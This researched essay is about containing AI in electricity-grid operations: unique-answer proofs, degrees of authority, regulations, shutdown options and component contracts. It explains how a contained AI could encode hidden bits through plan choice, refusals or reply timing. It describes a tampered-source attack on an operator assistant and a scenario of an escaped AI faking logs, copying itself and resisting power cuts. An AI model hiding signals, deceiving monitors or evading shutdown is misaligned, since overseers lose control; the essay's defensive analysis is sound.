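Suppose the batteries need 80 MWh between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., and in each hour they either charge at 20 MW or not at all. Electricity is cheapest from midnight to 3 a.m. and has a single higher price for the rest of the night. The table shows how each added rule narrows the AI's choices.

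| Rule | Plans left | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Charge in exactly four of the eight hours | 70 | 6.1 |
| Of those, pay the least | 5 | 2.3 |
| Of those, start charging the fewest times | 2 | 1 |
| Of those, finish earliest | 1 | 0 |

The last plan charges from 11 p.m. to 3 a.m. All 70 plans are safe for the line, so an ordinary gatekeeper would approve any of them, and the AI could use its choice as a signal. If the rate in each hour can be any multiple of 0.1 MW up to 20, there are about 6 quadrillion ways to deliver 80 MWh, enough for the choice to encode 52 bits a night.

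Giving an AI a choice also makes hidden flaws more dangerous. Suppose one in 10,000 acceptable designs has a weakness that the specification doesn't mention and that the AI could exploit later. If the criteria single out one design for unrelated reasons, the chance that it has the weakness is 1 in 10,000. If the AI may choose among 1,024 designs, the chance that at least one has the weakness is nearly 10 per cent, and the AI can pick that one. In general, *k* bits of choice can multiply the probability of a bad result by at most 2ᵏ.

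A weaker rule is therefore useful where requiring uniqueness is too strict. The verifier could accept a proof that at most 16 designs, for example, meet the criteria, which limits the AI's choice to 4 bits and raises the risk at most sixteenfold. Some of the choice can be removed without a proof. An AI can list ten parts in 3.6 million different orders, which gives it about 22 bits of choice, but a program outside the box can remove that choice by sorting the list.

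### Breaking ties

Dalrymple's example is a protective mask with a required cost, weight and efficiency. Many designs would qualify, and an AI could engrave a hidden message on one of them. To prevent this, the problem would also include a ranked list of perhaps 50 criteria, starting with how smooth the design is and then how uniform its curvature is. Nobody really cares about many of these criteria. Each one applies only to designs that tie on all the earlier ones.

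*Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI* uses a simpler list, which orders solutions from shortest to longest, with ties in alphabetical order, and takes the first. Defining a unique answer this way is easy, but proving that an answer is the unique one is much harder, because the AI has to rule out every other design as well as show that its own works. The essay suggests an interactive proof, in which the verifier asks the AI a series of unpredictable questions. In theory, this lets a verifier with little computing power check the answer to any problem that a computer could solve with a modest amount of memory, even if solving it took an enormous time. But it isn't clear how much extra work this would be for the AI.

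Well-chosen criteria can make the proof short. Suppose the price is the same all night and the engineers want the smoothest charging, meaning the smallest sum of the squares of the eight hourly rates *b*₁ to *b*₈. The rates have to add up to 80, so

*b*₁² + … + *b*₈² = 800 + (*b*₁ − 10)² + … + (*b*₈ − 10)².

The right side is 800 if every rate is 10 MW and more than 800 for any other plan, so one line of algebra rules out the other 6 quadrillion plans.

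Real engineering problems often have near-ties. Suppose the two cheapest routes for a £50 million power line differ in cost by £100. The AI must still pick the cheaper one, but which one that is depends on how somebody rounded the price of steel. An AI that could influence the price list could therefore choose the route. The engineers could instead count every route within 1 per cent of the cheapest as tied and use the next criterion to choose between them, which might cost up to £500,000.

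Somebody also has to write and rank the criteria. The ranking of fifty criteria could carry 214 bits of information, so an AI that helped to rank them could influence the answer before the problem reached the box. The human audits that Ammann wants might catch a dangerous criterion, but probably not a harmless-looking order that favours one design. Nobody cares about most of the tie-breakers, so people could draw lots for their order.

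### What would come out of the box

Dalrymple compares unsafe AI to uranium, which engineers put in a containment vessel to get useful work from it. In the version ARIA's programme is now developing, an AI in a sealed container writes a piece of software or a small neural network that does one job, and proves that this product meets certain criteria. Only the product goes into use. ARIA has considered a verified firewall for connections between infrastructure sites as a first demonstration. For a power grid, Ammann envisages a controller, a monitor and a backup controller, with a proof about how all three behave together.

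These products come with a proof of correctness, which is weaker than a proof of uniqueness. Programmers can write the same correct program in endless ways. Asking for the shortest one doesn't help much, because Chaitin's result also means that a fixed verifier can't prove that a long program is the shortest with its output. Similarly, reordering the 100 units in one layer of a neural network doesn't change what the network computes, so an AI could hide 525 bits in the order. Sorting the units prevents this, but the AI may still have many slightly different networks to choose from. Requiring uniqueness therefore suits plans and physical designs better than software, where a proof of correctness will usually have to be enough.

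In Dalrymple's most ambitious example, an AI would design and manage a factory that builds other factories, which would make only masks and similar protective equipment for use in a pandemic. The engineers would verify that the robots can't make anything else, such as drones. This avoids the dispute over DNA machines, because nobody has to work out which genetic sequences are dangerous.

The claim that the robots "can make only masks" has to hold for years of operation. A general-purpose robot arm that folds masks today could assemble something else after a software update. The proof would have to cover every program the robots might ever run, or the robots would need tools that are physically useless for anything but masks.

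### Refusals and timing

An AI that may answer or refuse can send up to one bit per problem, or 100 bits over 100 problems. This matters most if people choose each question based on the last reply. Suppose a utility asks for the best design for a new line along each of four routes, in order of preference, and the AI refuses the first three. The utility builds the fourth, so the AI has chosen the route even though its one answer was unique. *Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI* calls this "potentially fatal" to the approach.

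The essay suggests deciding in advance which question will follow each possible reply, and giving several AIs problems of different estimated difficulty to see whether any is holding back. Neither precaution is reliable while people can't tell how hard a problem is.

A stricter rule would retire an AI after its second refusal. Over 100 problems, that leaves 5,051 possible patterns of answers and refusals, or about 12 bits. The rule would also retire an honest AI that had met two problems it couldn't solve. Refusals matter less at the battery site, because the batteries stay at their safe default rate when the AI refuses.

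The time of a reply can carry information too. If an answer may arrive in any second of an hour, the AI can send almost 12 bits by choosing the second. Releasing every result, including a refusal, at a fixed time after the question prevents this. Christiano suggested ten minutes, and *Gatekeeper variation* suggests an hour. Delays this long make the scheme unsuitable for balancing a grid.

### A unique answer to the wrong question

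Christiano noticed that a solution can be deadly even if the genie had no influence over it. If almost all cures for cancer also killed everyone, the shortest cure probably would too. Requiring a unique answer stops the AI from deliberately exploiting an error in the specification, but it doesn't correct the error.

Searching for a single best answer may make such errors worse. Suppose a utility asks the repair planner for the cheapest schedule in which no tree touches a line before 31 December. The unique answer postpones trimming every tree that can wait until January, so the crews start the new year with more work than they can do. A planner that only had to find an acceptable schedule might have included some of those trees earlier. A specification that an AI can satisfy completely offers protection that is lost when the answer must also be the cheapest or lightest. Engineers can recover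 some of that protection by writing generous margins into the requirements before any tie-breaker applies, such as a limit on the work left over at the end of the year.

### How much work would qualify

Dalrymple told The Cognitive Revolution that between 5 and 12 per cent of GDP comes from tasks that people could specify tightly enough to have a unique solution. In an economy of £3 trillion, roughly the size of Britain's, that would be £150 billion to £360 billion a year. He didn't explain how he reached this estimate. It includes tasks that people could specify this tightly given enough time, and hardly any of those specifications exist. He called the scheme quite restrictive, and he no longer expects every developer to accept limits like these while their competitors race ahead.

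A commenter on *Gatekeeper variation* doubted that the scheme would be useful. He argued that the problems that call for a general AI are the ambiguous ones, and that a system that only satisfied precise constraints wouldn't be dangerous. Later work counts against the first claim, since Claude is a general-purpose model and its proofs about software libraries were exactly specified work. But the objection is still a good reason to doubt the upper end of Dalrymple's range, because much valuable work consists of deciding what the problem is.

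A utility could ask the repair planner for a unique schedule of outages, given the condition of each line, the crews available and a ranked list of criteria. But it couldn't ask for a unique explanation of the schedule in plain English, because there are countless good ways to write one. The crews would have to work from a printed form with blanks for the line, the date and the job.

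## How much authority AI holds today and how it can be withdrawn

Utilities already use AI without any of the proofs described so far, mostly in roles where it cannot issue commands. How much protection a utility needs depends on how much authority the AI has and whether the utility could withdraw that authority.

### Five degrees of authority

A forecasting AI predicts a quantity, such as tonight's demand, and leaves the decision to people or other programs. An advisory AI recommends a particular action. With more authority, an AI may act once a person approves, or after a set delay unless somebody objects. In closed-loop control, it continuously reads measurements and sends commands without waiting for anyone.

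| Degree | Charging batteries | Planning repairs | If nobody responds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | Predicts tonight's demand | Estimates which transformers will fail | Nothing happens |
| Advice | Suggests charging at 25 MW | Suggests replacing a transformer | Nothing happens |
| Action after approval | Charges at 25 MW once an engineer agrees | Books the replacement once an engineer agrees | Nothing happens |
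| Action unless vetoed | Charges at 25 MW after five minutes | Books the replacement after a day | The action goes ahead |
| Closed-loop control | Resets the rate every minute | Books crews and outages as reports arrive | The AI carries on |

Approval and veto have similar effects when an AI makes few requests, but they differ when it makes more than a person can check. Suppose an AI makes 60 requests in an hour, and the engineer on duty needs three minutes to check each one, so she can check only 20. The other 40 wait if the AI needs her approval, but go ahead unchecked if she has only a veto. A surge like this would probably come when the grid is in trouble.

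An AI can also influence more than it is formally authorized to control. Suppose the battery AI only forecasts demand, and an ordinary program sets the charging rate at 100 MW minus the forecast. If the AI predicts 65 MW, the program charges at 35 MW. If demand then reaches 80 MW, the line carries 115 MW. The AI had no authority over the batteries, but its forecast determined their charging rate without anyone checking it.

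An AI that only gives advice can still cause an unsafe action when the people using it are tired. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a review from the Australian research agency CSIRO, describes a hypothetical attack on an assistant that helps a transmission operator diagnose faults. The attacker tampers with a source the assistant consults, so it recommends a plausible but unsafe switching action. The human operator, short of time and worn down by too many alarms, accepts it. The attack doesn't require any flaw in the isolation between the assistant and the switches.

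### Where AI works now

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, published in December 2025 by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight partner agencies, gives the most useful overall picture. It arranges uses of AI by their distance from the physical equipment. Closest to the equipment, some controllers run small, pre-trained models that balance loads or keep a process in a known safe state. Farther away, AI looks for early signs of faults, predicts maintenance needs and advises operators. Large language models are typically used in the business offices, sometimes on data exported from the control network.

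The most capable models tend to have the least direct authority over equipment, while very simple models run some of the closed-loop control. The proposals to contain powerful AI would reverse this arrangement.

*Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the Texas grid operator ERCOT, describes systems that give control-room staff recommendations in real time. ERCOT values this advice for speeding up decisions at critical moments, when staff have the least time to check it. Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* reports that Santee Cooper, a South Carolina utility, is working with Google on AI forecasting. *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector* (Stewart, Yockey and colleagues, 2025), an Idaho National Laboratory study, assesses both the benefits and the consequences of using AI in transmission and distribution.

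The nuclear industry is more cautious. Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026) describes experts working through a mock case of AI that monitors a reactor in real time.

In maintenance, AI mostly finds problems and people decide how to respond. An EPRI executive told Utility Dive that utility managers who doubted AI five years ago now use it in innovative projects, along with drones and cloud computing. Mind Foundry's bridge inspection tool also works this way, though the agents the company hopes to build would be closer to the repair planner.

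CISA's guidance includes a fictional example of an AI that should detect generator failures 30 days ahead and cut downtime by a quarter. The only risk listed in the example is that the company might replace equipment too early. Missing a failing generator seems worse, because engineers who have come to rely on the AI may no longer be looking for problems. CISA warns about such overreliance elsewhere in the guidance.

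CISA also tells operators to compare false alarms with the number of real faults. Suppose 10 of a district's 1,000 transformers will fail next month. An AI correctly flags 9 of them and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the healthy ones, which is about 20. About two-thirds of its alarms are false, even though it classifies 98 per cent of the transformers correctly. Crews may start to ignore the alarms after enough wasted visits. If they trust the AI completely, they won't check the one failing transformer it missed.

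An AI can gain authority quickly. Google's cooling system went from giving advice to controlling the cooling directly in two years. Google made that change deliberately, but a utility could end up in the same position without deciding to if its staff stopped rejecting the AI's recommendations.

### Limits in the equipment and limits in the rulebook

Some limits on an AI hold even if people ignore the rules. For example, CISA recommends sending data out of the control network to the AI without giving the AI a standing connection back in. A one-way link enforces this whatever the AI's users decide. An instruction to keep a human in the loop usually works only if people follow it.

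A requirement for human approval can be enforced by procedure or by equipment. If the battery AI holds the password that sets the charging rate, and company policy requires it to wait for an engineer, the limit is only a procedure. If the batteries reject any command that lacks a code from the engineer's own key, the limit is in the equipment. This ensures that she approved the command, but she may have done so without thinking about it.

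| Limit | What enforces it | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| One-way data link out of the control network | Equipment | Somebody adds another connection |
| Cap on the charging rate, stored at the batteries | Equipment | Somebody reprograms the cap |
| Approval with the engineer's own key | Equipment, then her judgement | She approves without checking |
| Approval that company policy requires | Procedure | The AI or a hurried colleague skips it |
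| Staff who can work without the AI | Procedure | They get out of practice |

No equipment limit applies to an AI that the operator doesn't know about. Thapa and colleagues use the term shadow AI for AI systems that employees use without approval or records. For example, an engineer might ask a public chatbot how to set a protective relay and type in the answer. The chatbot has no official authority, but its answer has changed the grid's protection, and it isn't on any list of systems the operator could withdraw.

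### What official bodies ask for

CISA and its partners advise operators to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop. They write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology. They want every process that uses AI to be able to return to conventional automation or manual operation, and ask operators to set the thresholds for switching.

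This advice is sound but not binding, and it leaves the operator to set the numbers. The agencies also concede that when an AI controls equipment directly, problems can escalate before people notice. They suggest building points into these systems where a safety threshold or a second sensor triggers human intervention. Processes too fast for a person still need an automatic fallback.

Existing international standards for AI mostly concern office IT, according to the guidance, and AI systems may not meet the safety certifications that infrastructure requires. Nextgov's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission to examine more nuanced requirements for AI* (2025) reports that there were few agreed standards for AI and that the US regulator saw its existing safety principles as the starting point. The regulator's joint report with its British and Canadian counterparts calls for continuous monitoring, a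 modular approach and clear documentation, according to MeriTalk. The report also describes the pace of AI development as "somewhat antithetical" to the nuclear industry's slow process for making changes.

Many nuclear rules assume that people are present. Nuclear Engineering International lists gaps in the regulatory guides that would appear if AI took over from them. The largest group of affected guides covers periodic tests and monitoring that people now do by hand. Others specify how to keep the air in a control room breathable and its radiation low. If nobody worked there, those guides might need to focus on protecting the equipment instead.

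NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, also requires anyone in a real-time operating post that affects the reliability of the main grid to hold a NERC certificate. This keeps a qualified person formally in charge but doesn't limit how much of that person's work an AI may do. A New York audit of utilities' use of AI cited risk in a "growing dependency", Utility Dive reported.

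The European Union has gone furthest towards binding rules. Its AI Act classes AI as high-risk if it serves as a safety component in the supply of electricity, gas, heating or water, in road traffic or in critical digital infrastructure. The people who oversee such a system must be able to halt it in a safe state. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed the Act's high-risk duties to December 2027 for infrastructure and to August 2028 for AI inside products that already have their own safety laws.

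The battery AI should probably count as a safety component, because a mistake could overload the line. This isn't obvious, since its job is to charge batteries cheaply, and an operator could argue that the safety component is the separate cut-off device, not the AI.

### A default for actions nobody can undo

Thapa and colleagues published the broadest review of these problems in August 2026. They screened 250 publications, kept 226 and read them with 50 questions in mind, ten on each of five subjects: what AI enables attackers and defenders to do, how attackers get in, how failures spread, who is really in control, and how well organisations can respond. They concluded that bounded deployment, which limits an AI's authority, its connections and the damage it could do, should be the default for high-risk, safety-critical or irreversible actions.

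Thapa and colleagues' evidence for bounding AI systems is uneven. Of the 226 publications, 157 concern what AI enables attackers and defenders to do, but only 40 concern control and 23 how failures spread. Thapa and colleagues acknowledge that these counts reflect what people have written about, not how often things go wrong. Their recommendation is a considered judgement and does not rest on a comparison of bounded and unbounded systems. It is still reasonable, since an operator can later loosen limits that are too tight but may not get the chance to correct the mistake of giving an AI too much authority.

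The review's definition of bounded deployment includes a way to roll an action back, but some actions, such as felling a tree or scrapping a transformer, cannot be undone. For these, all the protection has to come beforehand, from a gate or a person's approval. The definition also sets no limit on how fast or for how long the AI may act, although machine speed is one of the review's main concerns.

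Thapa and colleagues are most persuasive on the gap between research and practice. Researchers usually test a safeguard offline, with full access to the model and against an attacker whose abilities they have fixed in advance. Operators have to keep the plant running with old equipment, incomplete measurements and AI that a vendor won't let them inspect. A defence that needs the model's weights or frequent retraining may therefore be useless to them, even if it worked well in the laboratory.

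One proposal is to measure the time from the first unsafe behaviour until somebody contains it, as well as how accurately a detector spots it. Suppose a detector at the battery site raises an alarm in one second, the operator takes two minutes to understand it, a supervisor takes four to approve a response, and the response takes one more to carry out. At 4 MW a minute, the flow on the line can rise by 28 MW in those seven minutes. Letting the operator act without the supervisor would save four minutes, while a detector twice as fast would save half a second.

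The review also lists the design of bounded deployments among six open research problems, so operators are supposed to adopt a default that researchers are still working out. Many of the parts exist, such as read-only access, narrow permissions and fixed fallbacks, but few operators have seen them work together on a live grid with old equipment.

### Why an AI becomes hard to remove

A utility may be unable to withdraw an AI it depends on, even if it has limited that AI perfectly. In *Load-Bearing*, a Carnegie Endowment study published in December, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) argue that American infrastructure is adopting AI faster than anyone is managing the risks. They compare this to the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet. Utilities have struggled with cyberattacks ever since. As AI replaces staff, people will have fewer chances to step in or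 reverse course. The researchers want protective measures now, before undoing the change becomes too expensive.

The grid increasingly depends on AI, and AI depends on electricity, water and telecommunications. This mutual dependence matters most after a blackout. *AI for the Grid*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, predicts that AI will help restore service quickly after outages. But if the AI that plans the restoration runs in a distant data centre, the operator can reach it only while the telephone exchanges and radio masts in between have power. If their batteries last four hours and the blackout lasts ten, the operator loses access to the plan after four hours. A printed copy of the plan, or a small model on a computer with its own generator, would avoid this.

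People's skills take longer to rebuild than equipment. CISA warns that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails. In *Preparedness for the AI Era Requires a Reserve of Critical Workers*, a commentary for the research organisation RAND, Price (2026) is concerned that if employers assume permanent automation is imminent, training and career paths for the next generation could collapse, leaving too few people for essential work.

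The delay makes this easy to miss. Suppose a utility has 60 control-room operators and needs 30 to run the grid by hand. Three retire each year, and a new one takes four years to train. If the utility stops hiring, it will have 30 left after ten years. To have replacements ready by then, it must start hiring again in year six, when it still has 42 operators and no visible shortage. If it waits until year ten, it will have only 18 left when the first trainee qualifies. The same delay applies to the repair planner's backlog of overgrown trees.

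Many operators may depend on one AI company's model, cloud service or update channel. A single fault or attack can then reach all of them, and withdrawing the model affects them all too. Suppose 100 battery sites are charging at 35 MW each when the company discovers a serious flaw. If it withdraws the model from every site at once and each drops to its safe rate of 20 MW, the grid loses 1,500 MW of demand, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. The company could instead withdraw the model from a few sites at a time, but the flawed version would keep running at the others. Operators would do better to agree on the order and speed of a withdrawal in advance.

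Contracts can make removal easier. CISA advises operators to ask whether a vendor's AI can run on the operator's premises without a constant connection to the vendor, and to keep control over switching its features off. Some industrial devices now come with AI built in and may need an internet connection to work. If an operator buys one without asking, cutting the connection during an attack might also stop the device.

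### Practice runs without the AI

Thapa and colleagues recommend regular exercises in running with degraded systems, because human control can't be assumed without practice. Grid operators already prepare this way for losing their main control centre. A NERC standard requires them to test every year that they can work from backup facilities for at least two hours. A utility could run the same kind of exercise with the AI switched off.

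It is hard to choose a day to test whether staff can manage with the AI switched off. Success on a mild Sunday in May is little evidence that they could manage on a hot evening in August, but switching the AI off on the hot evening could cause the blackout that the exercise is meant to prevent. Even if staff ran four exercises a year for three years and all succeeded, the results would still be consistent with a failure rate of up to 22 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

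A utility could rehearse running without the AI, using a simulator for hard days and the real grid for easy ones. It could also have staff write their own plan for some days before they see the AI's. This takes a few hours of work, poses no risk to the grid, and keeps staff in practice at making the decision, which merely approving the AI's plan may not do. For the repair planner, an engineer might choose next month's outages for one district and compare the list with the AI's. If nobody can produce a list, the utility can't remove the AI yet.

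### Cutting the power to an escaped AI

People usually suggest shutting the AI down as a last resort. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a white paper from Brown University (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), concluded in October that American officials could not legally do this fast enough. It sets out six responses to an AI that has escaped its operator's control, from the mildest to the most drastic.

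| Response | Who acts | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Detect and monitor | Developer or the firm using the AI | The AI hides what it is doing, or nobody is watching closely |
| Disconnect it and cancel its passwords | Developer or cloud provider | It has accounts that nobody knows about |
| Shut down the model | Developer | Copies run on machines that the developer doesn't control |
| Shut down the building | Data centre operator | The operator refuses, can't be reached or is compromised |
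| Force a network disconnection | Internet and data centre companies | Many companies must act, and missing one path is enough |
| Cut the electricity | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power takes over, or the AI uses computers abroad |

Cutting the electricity matters most in a moderate emergency, because in a mild one the company would switch off its own machines, and in a catastrophe officials might disregard the law. Colgan and colleagues imagine a firm that licenses a model, adapts it for cyber operations and runs it on rented machines. Over several weeks, the AI breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospitals, and extracts payments disguised as consulting fees. It sends the firm false logs, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong. The model's original developer has no control over the adapted version.

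The milder responses may all fail together in such a case. Colgan and colleagues argue that a hostile AI would try to cause this by deceiving or threatening the people who could stop it.

They identify five ways an order to cut the power could fail, including difficulty finding the AI, on-site backup power, and several legal and institutional uncertainties. The AI is hard to find because running a model takes far less computing than training one, so it could be in many smaller, less visible places. In two recent events, backup power kept data centres running when they lost their grid connection. If the utility had to cut power to the town's 8 MW data centre and could quickly reach only the switch for the whole line, the town would go dark while the data centre ran on its generators.

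Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026) explains that grid rules were not written for cases where an industrial site must be disconnected urgently, or where something happening inside a computing facility could harm people thousands of miles away. A court might eventually order the disconnection, but the AI could copy itself elsewhere in the meantime. Copying a one-terabyte model over a 10-gigabit connection takes about 13 minutes, which is less time than most courts would need to issue an order. Colgan and colleagues accept that cutting power is unlikely to work against an AI that can move faster than officials can find it and issue an order.

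They criticise current policy proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop an AI and neglecting how to carry out that decision. One proposal, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require developers to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their models, according to the office of Rep. Ted Lieu, in *AI models are escaping their cages*. This would strengthen the third response in the table. It could also conflict with CISA's advice to run AI on the operator's own premises, because a developer can't remotely shut down a model that has no outside connection. Adding a connection for that purpose would give attackers another way in. For infrastructure, it seems better to give the switch to the operator.

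The operator of a contained AI also has an easier task than the officials in the Brown scenario. She only has to disconnect the one wire that carries the charging rate, without having to find the AI or stop it from computing. The batteries then return to their safe setting. Removing the repair planner takes longer, because crews may already have its work orders for the next month. Someone has to go through those orders, cancel the bad ones and make sure any line already out of service is restored.

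## Whether systems that are safe alone are safe together

Suppose a second company builds a battery site on the 100 MW line, with its own AI and gatekeeper. Each company's engineers rely on the old records, in which other demand never exceeds 80 MW, and each gatekeeper accepts a proof that charging at 20 MW is safe. On a cold evening the town draws 80 MW, both sites charge at 20 MW, and the line carries 120 MW.

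Both proofs are correct, but each shows only that the line is safe if the other loads on it total at most 80 MW. For each site, those loads now include the other site and can total 100 MW.

Fresh meter readings don't help if both gatekeepers act on the same one. At a reading of 62 MW, the formula for short approvals allows another 33 MW for ten minutes. If both gatekeepers read the meter at the same moment, each approves 33 MW, and the load rises to 128 MW.

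Two repair planners in neighbouring districts can each schedule an outage that would be safe alone but is unsafe alongside the other. Each checks that the grid can manage without one line in their own district, but both book the outage for Tuesday, and the grid can't manage without both lines at once.

### Contracts between components

The standard remedy is assume-guarantee reasoning, which *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning* (Capucci and Myers, 2026) traces to work the computer scientist Amir Pnueli published in 1985. Each component has a contract that requires it to stay within set limits as long as the others stay within theirs. The contract for each battery site could read: "If everything else on the line draws at most 90 MW, this site will draw at most 10 MW."

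To combine such contracts, an engineer makes two checks:

1. The guarantees of the other components, together with what is known about the outside world, must imply each component's assumption.
2. All the guarantees together must imply the safety specification for the whole system.

The town draws at most 80 MW and the other site at most 10 MW, so together they stay within the 90 MW assumed for everything outside each site. The total is at most 80 + 10 + 10 = 100 MW, so the line is safe. If each site can draw 20 MW, the first check fails, because the assumed limit for everything else is 80 MW but the town and the other site can draw up to 100 MW.

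The engineer doesn't have to look inside either AI. A company can also replace its AI without asking the other company for a new proof, as long as the new AI meets the same contract.

Megawatts on one line are easy to divide because they add up, but voltage is harder. *Safely Mitigating Grid Imbalance* (2026), which concerns power converters in local networks, explains that each converter can stay within its own capacity independently, but the voltages depend on all the converters, so somebody has to assess their actions together. Contracts about voltage would therefore need a model of the network, and the shares might change whenever an operator switched a line.

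### Promises that depend on each other

Read literally, the two 10 MW contracts still permit the original overload. Suppose both sites charge at 20 MW while the town draws 80 MW. For each site, the rest of the load is then 100 MW, which is more than its contract assumes. Neither site has broken its contract, because the other site's excess made its assumption false.

The usual solution is to order the promises in time. Both sites start within their limits, and each site's contract requires it to stay within its own limit for the next minute if both sites have done so until then. If a site ever exceeded 10 MW, there would be a first minute in which this happened. Both sites would have stayed within their limits until then, so that site would have broken its contract. So if both sites meet their contracts, neither ever exceeds its limit.

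Capucci and Myers build this order into their definition. Let *s* be a component's state and *i* its input. The component meets its contract if

safe(*s*) and acceptable(*i*) ⇒ safe(next state),

safe(*s*) ⇒ acceptable(output).

The output depends only on the present state, so no component can wait for the others' good behaviour before it starts its own.

Engineers can avoid this circularity by fitting a battery site with a 10 MW limiter that works whatever the other site does. Unconditional guarantees are the safest, but many components can't provide them. A battery, for example, can steady the voltage only while the line is connected.

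The argument from a first breach works for promises to stay within a limit, but not for promises to act eventually. Suppose two repair planners each promise to restore their own line once the other has restored its line. Both can keep this promise forever while both lines stay out of service. To prevent this, someone has to set a deadline or decide which line is restored first.

### The price in unused capacity

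Fixed shares waste capacity. If the first site's batteries are full, its 10 MW goes unused, even though the second site could charge twice as fast with it. With twenty sites, each share is 1 MW, and on a night when only five of them need to charge, 15 of the 20 MW go unused.

A coordinator could lend out the idle shares. The first site would have to stop charging before the second went up to 20 MW, or the line could carry 110 MW until the first stopped. Each loan should expire, so that a lost message leaves a site with too little power instead of too much. The coordinator's program can be very simple because it only has to keep the total of the shares from exceeding 20 MW, but every site would then depend on it.

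Mohammadi, Kramer and Nagy (2026), in *Coordination Architecture Shapes Continuous Demand Response Outcomes in Building Districts*, tested how much control to centralise. They simulated 25 homes with heat pumps, solar panels and batteries, which had to keep their total demand at a steady target. A central optimiser that controlled everything missed the target by 8.8 per cent on average. It relied on a few homes for much of the adjustment, and homes were outside their comfortable temperature range 24.8 per cent of the time. Independent learning controllers spread the effort more evenly but could not hold the target.

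The best results came from controlling the batteries centrally and the heating in each home separately, with a 4.8 per cent miss and 16.8 per cent discomfort. This suggests a sensible division for contracts too, with a coordinator handling the quantity that everyone shares and each site handling what concerns only itself. However, the central optimiser had perfect forecasts, which no real district has, and Mohammadi and colleagues measured average performance without proving any limit.

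### Combining proofs of stability

Lyapunov functions, which prove that a system settles after a disturbance, are harder to combine than caps on power. Let *V*₁ and *V*₂ be the functions for two controllers. Alone, each falls at a rate equal to its own size. Suppose that the first controller's swings also disturb the second:

d*V*₁/d*t* = −*V*₁

d*V*₂/d*t* = −*V*₂ + *kV*₁

The sum *V*₁ + *V*₂ then changes at the rate −(1 − *k*)*V*₁ − *V*₂. If *k* is 0.6, the sum always falls, so it is a Lyapunov function for the pair, and nobody has to search for a new one.

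Capucci and Myers prove a general version of this for systems whose equations are much harder to work with. Connecting two systems uses up some of the first one's tendency to settle, and the proof for the combined system works only if some of that tendency is left. They call the amount a connection uses "slack". Slack adds up over a series of connections, so a long chain may fail the check even though each link passes it.

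If the second controller disturbs the first just as strongly, the pair still settles when *k* = 0.6. When *k* = 1.2, the sum grows at a rate of 0.2(*V*₁ + *V*₂), so the swings keep getting larger, although each controller would be stable alone. A pair can also fail the check and still settle. This happens if *k* is 1.2 in one direction only, and the engineer then needs a better certificate than the plain sum to show that the pair is stable.

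ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme helped fund this work, which is still pure theory. Capucci and Myers leave practical software for later. The theory could help with large grids by letting engineers certify each district separately and then check the connections, rather than run a single calculation for the whole network that may never finish. Albustami and colleagues had a calculation fail to finish on a network with 140 buses.

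### Many learning controllers on one network

Recent experiments mostly train controllers to respect a shared limit without proving that they will. *SafeDiSTL* (2026) points out that if every agent receives the same penalty when the group breaks a limit, an agent that did nothing wrong learns to change its behaviour too. The trainers therefore have to work out how much each agent contributed to the violation. Contracts settle this question in advance by giving each component its own share of the limit.

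Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PowerZooJax*, trained twelve devices on a simulated network with 141 buses: four batteries, four solar inverters and four flexible loads. Each device received its own voltage, its neighbours' voltages and a short summary of the rest. All voltages stayed within the normal band, 6 per cent either side of nominal, but they also did so with the devices switched off, so that test was too easy. When Pan and colleagues narrowed the band to 4 per cent, voltages went outside it in about 10 per cent of time steps with the trained devices, 12 per cent with a simple fixed rule and 18 per cent with no control. A training method designed to respect limits did worse than the fixed rule, at nearly 17 per cent.

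Results for electric-vehicle charging are similar. In *Safe Decentralized Operation of EV Virtual Power Plant with Limited Network Visibility* (2026), charging stations that saw only part of their network learned to operate with about 45 per cent fewer voltage violations than under other learning methods, and kept almost all buses above the lower voltage limit. This is a useful improvement, but no other component could safely rely on a limit that holds at almost all buses rather than all of them.

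### Six dips in 82 seconds

At about 7 p.m. on 10 July 2024, a lightning arrester failed on a 230 kV line in Virginia and caused a short circuit. The utility's equipment cut off the line within a fraction of a second. Many faults on overhead lines clear by themselves, so the equipment was set to reconnect the line up to three times from each end. This fault was permanent, so each attempt made the voltage nearby dip again, to between 25 and 40 per cent of normal. The times in the table come from NERC's *Incident Review*.

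| Dip | Seconds after the first | Cause | Length in milliseconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | The arrester fails | 42 |
| 2 | 0.5 | Both ends reconnect | 66 |
| 3 | 15.9 | One end tries again | 58 |
| 4 | 21.3 | The other end tries again | 50 |
| 5 | 76.2 | The first end's last attempt | 66 |
| 6 | 81.7 | The other end's last attempt | 59 |

During these 82 seconds, about 1,500 MW of demand disappeared, all of it from data centres. Their own protection systems had switched them to backup power, and the utility had not disconnected any of them.

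Data centres switch to backup power in several ways. Some have batteries that take over during a dip and return the load to the grid when the voltage recovers. Others use a flywheel and a diesel engine, and usually stay off the grid until somebody switches them back by hand. Many also count dips, and typically, if they detect three within a minute, they stay on backup power until a person reconnects them. NERC's *Large Load Disturbance & Industry Efforts* (2025) calls this the "3 strikes you're out" philosophy. About 1,260 MW of load left the grid at the third dip, 16 seconds after the first, and did not return for hours.

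With so much demand gone, frequency rose to 60.047 cycles a second and voltage to 7 per cent above normal. Operators brought the voltage down by switching off capacitor banks, which support it. The grid came to no harm, but planners had prepared for suddenly losing large generators, not this much demand.

The utility's equipment cleared all six faults correctly, and each data centre protected its computers as intended. The problem arose because the line reconnects several times and the data centres disconnect after three dips. A contract could have prevented most of the loss, either by limiting the utility to two dips in any minute or by requiring the data centres to stay connected through more of them. Operators had not anticipated the loss, so nobody was in a position to propose either term.

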